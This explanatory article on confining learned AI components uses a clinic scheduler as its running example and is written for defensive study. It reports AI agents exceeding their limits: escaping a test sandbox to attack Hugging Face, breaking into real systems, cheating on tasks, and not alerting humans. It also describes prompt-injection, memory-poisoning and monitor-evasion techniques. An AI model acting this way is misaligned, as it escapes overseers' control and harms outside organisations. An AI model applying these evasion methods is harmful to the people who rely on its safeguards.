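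Eisenach and colleagues say they have "no session-wide safety theorem". They have proved theorems about individual checks, but argue only informally that the checks work together. They also acknowledge that they haven't proved that malicious Lean code can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it. The informal argument doesn't cover L3M's unrestricted shell, which is available only under a special grant.

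The theorems cover what a tool call can do, not whether the model should make it. Limited access also doesn't guarantee secrecy, because an agent that can read a secret key and upload files can upload the key in a file.

The researchers also measured how much an agent could do using only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 computer tasks. With only these tools, it solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once. When it could also run shell commands, it solved 41.7%.

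The researchers conclude that the limited tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. The limited tools had 18 successful attempts and the shell had 34, which is closer to half. Claude Code solved 59.5% with all permission checks off. Not all of the gap between it and L3M comes from the limits, since L3M did worse even with a shell. The researchers say this is because they haven't tuned their system yet.

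### What every proof assumes

A proof about source code holds only if the trusted base works as the proof assumes. Drossopoulou and colleagues wrote the shop in a language with private fields, unforgeable references and no ambient authority. Programs in that language run one step at a time, and it leaves out common features such as exceptions. A shop written in ordinary Python would not meet these conditions.

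TACIT's trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled code and about 1,000 lines of reusable library code. Programmers can also mark a library module as safe by hand when the compiler can't verify that it is. If they are wrong, the compiler will accept unsafe programs that use the module. Computer-checked proofs exist for the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that the restricted mode still needs its own proof.

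Proofs can contain mistakes. Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof that several popular textbooks had reproduced. That proof relied on the false assumption that deleting rights could never help cause a leak in systems with one-step commands. The errors did not invalidate the paper's main result. Having a computer check proofs makes such errors much less likely, but the checking program then becomes part of the trusted base.

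The policy also has to be right, because the shop can prove that its balance never falls and still send out two items for one payment. In L3M, a change that breaks a theorem won't build, but an agent allowed to improve the system's own code could weaken the theorem until its change passes. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want somebody other than the agent to control the theorems and the standards for judging its work.

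Finally, the component must not be able to bypass the interface that the proof covers. TACIT can let an agent start outside programs from an approved list, but Scala's types don't limit what those programs do. TACIT and L3M also leave covert channels, such as signals sent through timing, out of scope.

Even if the clinic proves that its facet can only move appointments, it still has to check every other way of changing the record, which might include the receptionist's screen, a nightly import, the backup program and the database administrator's account. If the scheduler can find the administrator's password in a settings file, it can rewrite the notes without calling the facet.

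## How can a component affect state it is not allowed to write?

Suppose the clinic lets the scheduler reach the record only through its facet and change only slot fields. The scheduler may still have the authority to change other things, because other programs act on what it writes, and so does the scheduler itself the next time it runs.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy, a designer of KeyKOS, named the confused deputy problem in 1988 and gave its standard example. A company sold time on a shared computer, where customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler the right to write in the system directory SYSX, so that it could collect statistics in a file there called STAT. SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records.

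A customer told a compiler to write its debugging output to BILL, the file that held billing data. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

The clinic would have the same weakness if it ran a report program that saved the day's appointment list under any file name the scheduler supplied. The scheduler could supply the name of the letter template file, and the report program would overwrite the templates with the list.

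The fix is to pass a capability with the request. If the customer has to supply an open file handle instead of a name, the attack fails because the customer cannot get a handle to BILL. The compiler writes debugging output to the handle it received and statistics to its own handle. The clinic's booking program could similarly create one output file and give the scheduler a handle to only that file.

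### When the deputy is a language model

Handles protect the compiler because its code determines which handle it uses for each purpose. A language model makes that choice based on the text it reads. Suppose the clinic also has an office assistant, a model that answers messages and is allowed to edit patients' notes. The scheduler sends it a message claiming that a doctor wants an allergy removed from a patient's notes. The scheduler has no handle to the notes, but if the message persuades the assistant, the assistant will use its own handle to remove the allergy.

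The clinic can prevent this by letting the assistant use only the handles that came with a message while it deals with that message. Code outside the model has to enforce this limit. The limit makes the assistant less useful, since it can no longer do anything for the scheduler that the scheduler couldn't do itself.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restrictive defence called SEAgent. It gives every agent, tool and database fixed labels and tracks how information flows between them. Policies specify which paths to block and which to refer to the user. The clinic could require a receptionist's approval whenever a message from the scheduler leads to an edit of the notes. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests. They assume the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their task only when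 hostile input prompts them to.

A policy that depends on who sent a message needs a reliable record of the sender. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested this in three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In each, a helper agent put a false sender label into its report. Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label couldn't pass as real. In Codex CLI, the main agent had no way to tell the false label from a real one. The test didn't show whether the main agent would have acted on the false label.

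A model that controls access can also be tricked into granting it. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, replayed answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts that tell a model to grant access only to someone who gives a secret code. The paper examined 77 of these prompts for which the model accepted the right code and refused a wrong guess. For 43 of them, the model also granted access in response to a short phrase that merely claimed to be the correct password.

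His remedy is to have the model only extract the code from the message, while ordinary software compares it with the right one. The extracted text can match at most one code, so no single message can open two accounts, however the model behaves. The clinic's assistant could likewise find the booking reference in a patient's email and let the booking program check it.

### Changing the rules instead of the record

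The clinic's booking rules are in the same record as the appointments, so a component with write access to the whole record could give itself more permissions.

GitHub's coding agent Copilot had this weakness in 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). Dongol explains that Copilot asked the user before running a terminal command but could edit the project's files without asking. One of those files contained a setting that could turn off every confirmation. An instruction hidden in source code could make the agent change that setting and then run a command. The check on commands was useless because it depended on a file the agent could edit.

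If W is the component's write scope and G is the set of places that determine anyone's rights, the clinic needs at least:

W ∩ G = ∅

W and G must not overlap. Besides the booking rules, G includes the counters behind any daily cap, the list of open grants, the agents' settings, stored approvals and any script that runs automatically. Li and colleagues found, for example, that Codex CLI's reviewer, a model that approves or refuses the agent's actions, stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The clinic must also check whether other programs copy data from W into G. If a nightly job built the list of permitted users from a field the scheduler could edit, the scheduler could change that list indirectly.

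The simplest remedy is to move everything in G out of the component's reach. Microsoft did something close to this in version 1.104 of VS Code, the editor Copilot runs in. The agent now has to ask before editing the workspace's settings files, and only the user can turn on automatic approval of terminal commands.

A restriction on writing to a file must cover every way of writing to it. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even when the user had turned off approvals, but a shell command could still write there. When Li and colleagues tested this with a real model, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. With approvals off, all three agents could also write to their own settings files. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the agents then adopted the new settings.

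### Withdrawing rights before the first untrusted read

An agent sometimes has a good reason to edit its settings. Dongol's other remedy is a fence, which withdraws certain rights as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

1. The scheduler starts a session with the right to edit its own settings, such as the order in which it lists free slots.
2. It asks to read a patient's comment. Before passing on the text, the monitor withdraws that right and turns off any automatic approval.
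3. The comment tells the scheduler to change its settings. If the model obeys, the monitor refuses the request.
4. The right returns only in a new session, when the comment is no longer in the model's input.

Step 2 has to do both things because, if the monitor only turned off automatic approval, the scheduler could turn it on again by editing the settings. Timing also matters. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), one example agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its right to send messages. An instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret before it gives up that right. Giving up the right between the two reads would protect the secret, but not private data the agent already held.

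To state what a fence achieves, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. For any run τ, TE(τ) is the list of trusted inputs and effects, in order. The agent has relative integrity if, for every run τ whose list can vary while the trusted inputs stay the same, the reference has a run τ̂ from a matching start with:

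TE(τ̂) = TE(τ)

The reference may read different untrusted text to reach the same result. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If text in the email makes the agent pay Mallory as well, relative integrity fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. If the text makes the agent pay Mallory instead of Bob, the payment is still theft, but relative integrity holds because an invoice naming Mallory as the payee would have had the same effect. Relative integrity only rules out harm that the plan would never allow, so somebody has to make the plan safe, for instance by having it pay only known billers.

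Dongol proves that an agent has relative integrity if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and those tools stay withdrawn while that text can still influence the model. This holds for any plan and any wording of the attack. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, verified this result and both remedies for the Copilot case.

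The proof assumes that the plan, the monitor and the user's inputs are trustworthy, and that an injected instruction leads to a single tool call whose result the agent doesn't store. It also assumes that the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, but many coding agents choose each step based on what they have just read. For Copilot, Dongol treats the path the agent follows when it obeys no injection as the plan. His model of Copilot also assumes that the user never approves the command, so it doesn't cover a user who approves everything.

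A complete fence would be impractical for the clinic. The scheduler has to read comments before it moves anyone, so withdrawing its right to make moves would stop its work. In Dongol's banking example, the fence also blocks payment of the legitimate bill. Fencing off only the settings would hardly affect the clinic's work, but the theorem would then no longer cover the scheduler as a whole. A comment could still cause an unwanted move, which the patch checks would have to catch.

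### Notes that come back as instructions

A fence also can't protect against text that the agent saves for later, like the injected instructions in ChatGPT's "Memories" described earlier. Suppose a patient's comment leads the scheduler to save a note that this patient always gets the first slot. The next day, the scheduler starts a new session with its rights restored and the note in its input. The comment is no longer in the input, so the note looks like the scheduler's own knowledge.

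*Ring-0 by Default* examines this problem by treating an agent as an operating system. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found none for 65, most of which were protections. They then tested 25 mechanisms on the three coding agents, using the same model throughout, in containers with no internet access. In many runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed what the surrounding software would allow regardless of what the model decided.

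In all three agents, text written to a memory file appeared in the model's input at the next session. If the file belonged to the user rather than to one project, the text appeared in every project. Deleting the file didn't remove every copy, because the text was already in the session's transcript, the agent's record of the conversation. A clinic that found a bad note would have to search the transcripts too.

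When a user resumes an old session, the agent loads the session's transcript. Li and colleagues added a false record to the transcript, and all three agents loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs of each. The agents ignored a record in the wrong format, so they checked a record's format but not its source. With approvals off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts.

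A stranger can't add a false record directly, because that requires write access to the user's files, but a misled agent might add one. These tests show what text reaches the model but don't measure how often the model obeys it. They also cover particular versions of the software, run without a person present, and the products may have changed since. The researchers recommend storing an append-only log outside the agent, checking a transcript before loading it, and having someone review notes and record where each one came from.

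### A reader that cannot act

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and prevents the part of an agent that acts from seeing unapproved notes. It uses two models. The reader can search all of the untrusted memory but has no tools. The acting model plans and calls tools, but in place of an untrusted note it receives an opaque handle, a label that reveals nothing about the note's contents.

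Suppose a patient's comment from last week includes her daughter's phone number, and the receptionist now types "text appointment 12's daughter about the new time".

1. The acting model asks the reader to find the daughter's number.
2. It receives a handle. It would receive the same handle if the reader had found nothing.
3. It calls the texting tool with the handle in place of the number.
4. PerMIT pauses the call and shows the receptionist the exact text that the handle stands for, its source and the task.
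5. If the receptionist accepts, PerMIT stores a trusted copy of the number for use with the texting tool, and the call goes ahead. If the text turns out to be an instruction to send the patient list elsewhere, the receptionist rejects it, and the call doesn't happen.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement and checked the versions for a single user in Lean. Under the first, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted memory:

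DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is everything PerMIT displays to the user plus the user's decisions, and Beh is everything the acting model does. If DT is the same, Beh is the same, so hidden text can influence the acting model only through what the user saw.

Both theorems assume that PerMIT labels each piece of text with its true source, never alters stored text and displays it faithfully. They also assume that every approval is correct, so a receptionist who approves a bad value defeats the protection.

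The researchers tested PerMIT with Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks in which an email plants text in an agent's memory and a later request triggers it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with four models.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searchable memory, no defence | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, approving everything | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
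| PerMIT, the same model decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came before anything was rejected, which suggests that the separation matters more here than the quality of the decisions. But PerMIT also searches memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. The zeros in the bottom row are weak evidence that models are good at rejecting harmful text, because in some cases the reader had already left it out. The researchers haven't tested attackers who adapt their text to the model that decides what to reject.

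When models made the decisions themselves, they wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests. Two much smaller models rejected 8% to 32%. Average scores on ordinary memory tasks were 83% to 93% when the models decided, compared with 89% to 97% when every decision was correct.

Users can also share approvals. Once enough of them have approved a note for the same tool, others can use the note without a check. A panel settles disputes. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a harmful note would get through in at most 0.9% of attempts, assuming that an honest reviewer catches it 60% of the time and that the attacker controls only two identities. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all run the same model.

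### Five moves that empty a doctor's day

A PerMIT approval covers one value and one tool, but not the combination of values in a call. If a receptionist has approved a phone number and, on another day, a message, the agent can later send that message to that number without asking, even though nobody approved the two together. Any limit that checks one item at a time has this gap, including the clinic's checks on patches.

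Suppose Dr Lund works only in slots 13 to 16 and has five appointments there. Slots 1 to 12 hold 31 appointments out of a possible 36. During the morning the scheduler submits five patches, each moving one of her patients to a free place before slot 13. Every patch changes a single slot field, uses a valid slot number and leaves at most three appointments in the slot. After the fifth patch, the early slots are full, other clinicians have to see Dr Lund's patients, and she has no appointments when she arrives.

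An invariant can prevent that exact result. If the clinic requires every clinician on duty to have at least one appointment, the monitor will reject the fifth patch, but Dr Lund will still have only one patient left. Raising the minimum to four would protect four of her appointments. But on a day when only three people had booked with her, the record would break the rule from the start, and the monitor would reject every patch that didn't correct the violation.

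The clinic wants to limit how many patients the scheduler takes away from her, but the current record can't show this. If she has one appointment left, the scheduler may have moved four others, or only one person may have booked. A check that looks only at the record must give the same answer in both cases, so the monitor needs some history, and how much it needs depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the monitor needs |
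|---|---|
| No slot holds more than three appointments | The record after the patch |
| A patch changes at most five appointments | The record before and after the patch |
| Dr Lund ends the day with at most two fewer appointments than she started with | A copy of the morning's record |
| The scheduler moves at most two of her appointments away | A count of the scheduler's own moves |
| No patient moves twice in a day | A log of moves |

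The morning's copy doesn't show whether the scheduler or the receptionist moved a patient. It also doesn't show when a patient was moved to another slot and back, although the letter program may have sent her a letter after each move.

Dongol's banking example also requires counting payments. A list of known billers blocks a payment to a stranger but not a second payment to a listed biller. That second payment violates relative integrity because the reference includes only one. To enforce this while the agent runs, the monitor must keep a record of the first payment. Dongol's model does not cover attacks that split a theft into several smaller transfers.

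The clinic should keep one count of moves for the scheduler and any helpers it calls, because otherwise each helper could move two more patients. The monitor must check and update the count in a single step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the last permitted move. A daily limit would still let the scheduler take one patient from Dr Lund every day for a month, so the clinic may want a monthly limit too.

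An attacker can also mislead a component into using up its allowance. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected instruction makes an agent use its only permitted message before it can send its planned reply. If a comment makes the scheduler waste its two moves, the receptionist will have to make the useful moves by hand.

### Confinement and covert channels

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described a related problem, which he called the confinement problem. A customer gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass it on. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program may send the customer's bill to the program's owner, and the amount could encode some of the data. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson called this last kind of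 path, which isn't intended for communication, a covert channel. Li and colleagues point out that running an agent in a container poses the same problem.

In the clinic, the calendar slots could carry information, just as the bill could. A patch with up to five changes selects one of about 5.0 × 10¹¹ arrangements, so it can carry up to log₂(5.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 39 bits, enough for four letters of ordinary text. Anyone who can see the calendar could read them.

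The timing of a message can reveal information even when its content does not. Dongol describes an agent that may send only the exact reply its user has approved. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send some private data first. The monitor allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. The recipient gets the same message either way, but gets it one step earlier if the two match. Somebody who can time the message therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply.

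A component can use a covert channel to direct another component to make changes that the first is not allowed to make. Suppose the scheduler's supplier also wrote the clinic's invoice program. The scheduler reads patients' comments, and the invoice program can change bills. The clinic has given them no way to exchange messages, but the scheduler could vary the timing of its actions to signal which patients to overcharge. Unless the clinic has closed such channels, it should assess the two programs as one component with both sets of rights.

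Lampson proposed that a confined program call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined, and that the customer determine what goes out through the bill and the covert channels. The clinic could, for example, release every proposal exactly one minute after requesting it, however quickly the scheduler finishes. This would hide the scheduler's timing but delay each change by a minute, and the choice of slots could still carry 39 bits per patch.

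## Will a learned component test its limits?

A gap in the clinic's limits does no harm until the scheduler uses it, and an ordinary faulty plug-in would find one only by luck. Suppose a plug-in sends a request to move appointment 12 to slot 9, and the facet refuses because the slot is full. A plug-in with a bug will probably repeat the request and be refused every time. A learned scheduler can send a different request. It may propose slot 10, which is what the clinic bought it to do. It may also try to edit the limit of three appointments per slot, or request the move through the office assistant. The model's training affects which of these it is likely to try.

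### How training can favour a gap

Many models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a wrapper is used during training, the actions it blocks add nothing to the score. An action that breaks the rules but gets past the wrapper can score as high as one that follows the rules, and it will score higher on average if it succeeds more often.

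Suppose the scheduler at first uses some gap in one attempt out of 1,000. Attempts that use the gap succeed 90% of the time, and honest ones 30%. In a simplified kind of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its success rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. The odds of using the gap triple with every round:

odds after n rounds = (1/999) × 3ⁿ

After seven rounds the odds are about 2.2 to 1, so 69% of attempts use the gap. Real training is messier, but it pushes in the same direction, even if nobody intends the result. Meanwhile, the wrapper blocks a smaller share of attempts, so the clinic would see fewer refusals each week and could easily conclude that the scheduler had learned the rules.

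A model can score much higher by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It designed the test to measure skill, not to provoke cheating, and notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Still, training that accepted answers obtained by cheating would strongly reward cheating.

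### Overreach, persistence and learned habits

A component can exceed its limits simply because it has wrong information about them. The clinic's scheduler might delete appointments because somebody told it the live record was a practice copy. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after being wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims.

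A false belief that it had no internet access doesn't explain everything the model did. In four of the six runs, it eventually recognised that its target was real but continued. Such a belief also can't explain an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

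A component may also know the limit and keep trying to exceed it because it can't complete its task otherwise. On a day with no valid arrangement, the clinic's scheduler would have to give up or break the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a test of hacking skill in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. If the agents had been equally likely to discuss every task, the share would have been about 22%. The unsolved tasks probably included many that were impossible.

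METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but rarely stopped because of it. None of them alerted a human. METR relied heavily on AI models to read the records and warns that these models probably made mistakes that METR didn't catch. But OpenAI published similar examples of the agents' reasoning, so the general finding doesn't depend on METR's analysis alone.

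The agents spent much of their effort satisfying a check that they wrongly believed the test would make. According to OpenAI, this gained them nothing. A component can therefore probe a limit because of what it has inferred about the monitor, even if the inference is wrong.

The component may also have learned in training that probing is rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the incident, and METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. The news site The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to investigate the role of training after serious cases.

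These causes can overlap in a single run, but each needs a different remedy. Accurate instructions prevent accidental overreach. A persistent component needs an acceptable way to stop, and a component that has learned to probe needs different training.

### When models stopped

Some agents in the OpenAI incident declined to take part after discovering what the others were doing. METR counted about 1,200 agents in contact with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the other 500 may have finished before it began, so they can't all be counted as examples of restraint. Of the 533 agents already active as the attack developed, more than 90% joined.

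The newest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents had already broken in when it concluded that the target was real and stopped its attack on its own. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models behave better. The six bad runs were about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure restraint, because a run in which the model had no working connection, or no reason to use one, shows little about what it would have done with both.

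OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. This figure comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident to look for such behaviour. In the earlier tests designed to tempt models, Claude Sonnet resisted every injection in the TACIT trials, while PORTICO had to block dozens of forbidden requests.

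The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in skill tests that asked models to attack software, with some of the usual safeguards off. They are therefore poor evidence of how often a scheduler would misbehave in normal use. But they do show that a model can go far outside its task without anyone asking it to, which is reason enough not to rely on good behaviour alone.

### What a thousand attempts can do

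Even a very small chance of finding a gap adds up. If each attempt has a chance *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 2% in 20 attempts and 63% in 1,000. Limiting the scheduler to 20 attempts a day therefore greatly reduces the chance of a success on any one day. But the scheduler would reach 1,000 attempts after 50 working days, so a daily limit only delays a success unless somebody investigates the failed attempts.

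Retries also help honest work. Suppose each honest attempt at a difficult rearrangement has a 30% chance of success.

| Attempts | Chance that honest work succeeds | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Allowing 20 attempts instead of three helps honest work a lot. Attempts beyond 20 do almost nothing except increase the risk. If the task is impossible, none of the attempts help honest work.

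Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can overstate or understate the risk. It understates the risk when a component remembers its failures and doesn't repeat them. Suppose one of 1,000 possible requests gets past the monitor. Random guessing with repeats has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 tries, but a component that never repeats a guess is certain to find it. If every refusal also reveals which half of the remaining requests contains the one that works, ten refusals are enough to identify it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

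Components can also share what they find. If 1,200 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a gap and using it, an average of 1.2 will do so. If the agents can exchange messages, one that finds the gap can tell the other 1,199. The agents in the OpenAI incident were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that together they reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached.

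But copies of the same model tend to make the same requests. If 1,000 runs contain only 30 different requests, the chance of success is about 3%. The 0.1% might also describe uncertainty about the monitor instead of luck in each attempt. If one monitor in 1,000 has a gap that any attempt would find, and the others have none, the chance of success is 0.1% whether there is one attempt or 1,000. The clinic can use the formula to see why the number of attempts matters, but it shouldn't treat the 63% as a forecast.

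### Shields that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem early because a learner explores by trying actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference publication 2018) adapted an idea from software verification by placing a shield, a program that prevents unsafe actions, between the learner and its environment. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace an unsafe one. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield as a wrapper around the environment, like the clinic's facet around the record.

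A shield also checks what could happen after a change, which the facet doesn't. Suppose the clinic promises patients who phone with an urgent problem a place in one of the next two slots, and never moves other patients at such short notice. During slot 4, only one place is free across slots 5 and 6, and the scheduler sends a request to move appointment 12 into it. The facet accepts because no slot would hold more than three appointments. If an urgent patient phones a minute later, the clinic has to break its promise. A shield would refuse the move because it could leave the clinic with no way to keep that promise.

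To find such situations in advance, the designers build a simplified model of the environment and treat it as a game against the learner. They start with W₀, the set of all states in which no rule is broken, and repeatedly remove the states from which the rules can't be guaranteed:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : some action keeps every possible next state in Wᵢ}

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the learner can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state is in W. In the clinic, the first round removes the state with no free place in the next two slots, because an urgent call could come next.

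If the model is right and every action passes through the shield, the rules hold from the first day of training, even if the learner never learns anything useful. The learner then has no chance of finding a gap, however many times it tries, and the designers don't have to understand it. They also want the shield to interfere as little as possible, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes this ideal as intervening only when the system would otherwise surely break a rule.

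*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, ignoring how well each safe action would serve the task. The paper's shield simulates the safe options and favours those with better predicted results. In small grid-based test worlds, looking only a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path. The clinic's best fallback is to leave the appointment where it is, because a random safe move would give a patient a time that nobody chose, even though it obeyed every rule.

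The shield must also stay in place after training. If it replaces every bad action with a good one without signaling this to the learner, and the learner is rewarded for the result, the learner may never learn to avoid the bad action.

### When the shield's model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield's model to be conservative, meaning it must include everything that might happen in the real environment. If the clinic's model assumes that three rooms are always open, and a burst pipe closes one, the shield may already have allowed a schedule that no longer fits. But if the model includes too many unlikely events, the shield refuses moves that would have been fine.

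Some shields work with probabilities and allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated environment, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and hides actions that are too risky. Users don't have to write or read the model, which makes shields much easier to adopt. But if the simulation leaves something out, the shield leaves it out too, and the omission may go unnoticed.

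Usually the true probabilities are unknown, and designers have to estimate them from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a shield built on single best estimates can violate its safety requirement. Their shield uses a range of probabilities that fit the data and assumes the worst. In simplified form, it allows an action *a* if:

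max over p ∈ P of risk(a, p) ≤ y

Here P is the set of probabilities that fit the data, and *y* is the risk that the system may still take. Suppose the clinic accepts a 5% risk of breaking its promise to urgent patients, and a certain move carries an estimated 4% risk based on past records. A shield that relies on this estimate alone allows the move. If the records also fit a risk of 7%, the robust shield blocks it. More data might narrow the range to 3.5% to 4.5%, and the robust shield would then allow the move.

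Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield keeps the risk within the limit at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, there is up to a 5% chance that the shield relied on misleading data and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Other designs learn the shield's model during training. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimates every 1,000 episodes by default, so it can act on a wrong estimate for that long. The researchers compare it with a shield that has the true model, which they expect to do best. The formal guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on how accurately a learned part of the system estimates risk. That part therefore belongs to the trusted base, but it is likely to be least accurate early in training, when the learner makes the most mistakes.

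Errors in a shield's model are more dangerous when the component learns than when it acts at random. If the shield wrongly permits an action that earns a high score, training will make that action more common. Training favours actions that exploit a gap in an ordinary wrapper in the same way.

Shields suit the clinic's scheduler fairly well, because the schedule is simple and the staff know what can go wrong. They suit a general agent on a networked computer much less well, because a model of the environment can't include flaws its designers don't know about. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the July incident, but the agents used flaws that nobody had known about.

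### What a refusal should reveal

An honest scheduler does better if it is told why the facet refused a move, which is why PatchBoard gives its workers reasons. If the reason is "slot 9 is full", the scheduler can try slot 10. If it gets only "refused", it might try slot 9 again or give up too early. A clear refusal can also correct a false belief, as clear instructions can. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated clearly which systems were part of the test.

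But detailed reasons also speed up a search for gaps, as the halving example shows. The clinic can give full reasons for refusals that are part of normal work, such as a full slot or an outdated version number. For anything outside the write scope, it can use one fixed message: "This is outside your task. Stop and report that you could not finish." The message shouldn't reveal which check failed or how close the request came to passing. Vague messages only slow the search, so the limit has to hold even if the scheduler knows every rule.

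The message also needs to give the scheduler an acceptable way to stop. If the booking program counts "no valid move found" as a failure, the scheduler has a reason to keep trying. OpenAI is training its models by rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The clinic can count "no valid move found" as a completed job and pass the problem to the receptionist.

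### Limits, alerts and the training signal

Like the count of moves, a limit on attempts should include those made by any helpers and carry over when the scheduler restarts. It should also cover effort, since one very long attempt can contain many small probes. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning were the main contributors to its incident. A tight limit will sometimes stop legitimate work just before it succeeds, but that does little harm when the task is moving appointments.

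A limit works best if somebody reviews the requests it blocks. Suppose the scheduler makes 200 requests a day and one in ten fails because a slot is full. If every failure sent an alert, the staff would get 20 a day and soon ignore them. But the scheduler never needs to edit the notes, so the clinic can send an alert the first time it makes a request to do so. The clinic can simply count the ordinary refusals and check them if the number rises sharply.

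Somebody must also have the authority to act on an alert. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled the first security problems in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The clinic could use a simpler rule and suspend the scheduler automatically after one request outside its write scope. A patient could then stop the scheduler by planting an instruction in a comment, so the clinic needs a receptionist who can take over.

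The supplier might also collect the clinic's logs and train the next version of the scheduler to avoid refusals. This is useful if the scheduler learns not to request full slots. But when the refusals are for forbidden edits, the training rewards the scheduler equally for no longer attempting them and for attempting them in a way the monitor misses, and the logs look the same in both cases. The clinic could therefore share ordinary refusals, such as those for full slots, with the supplier and keep refusals of forbidden edits for its own staff.

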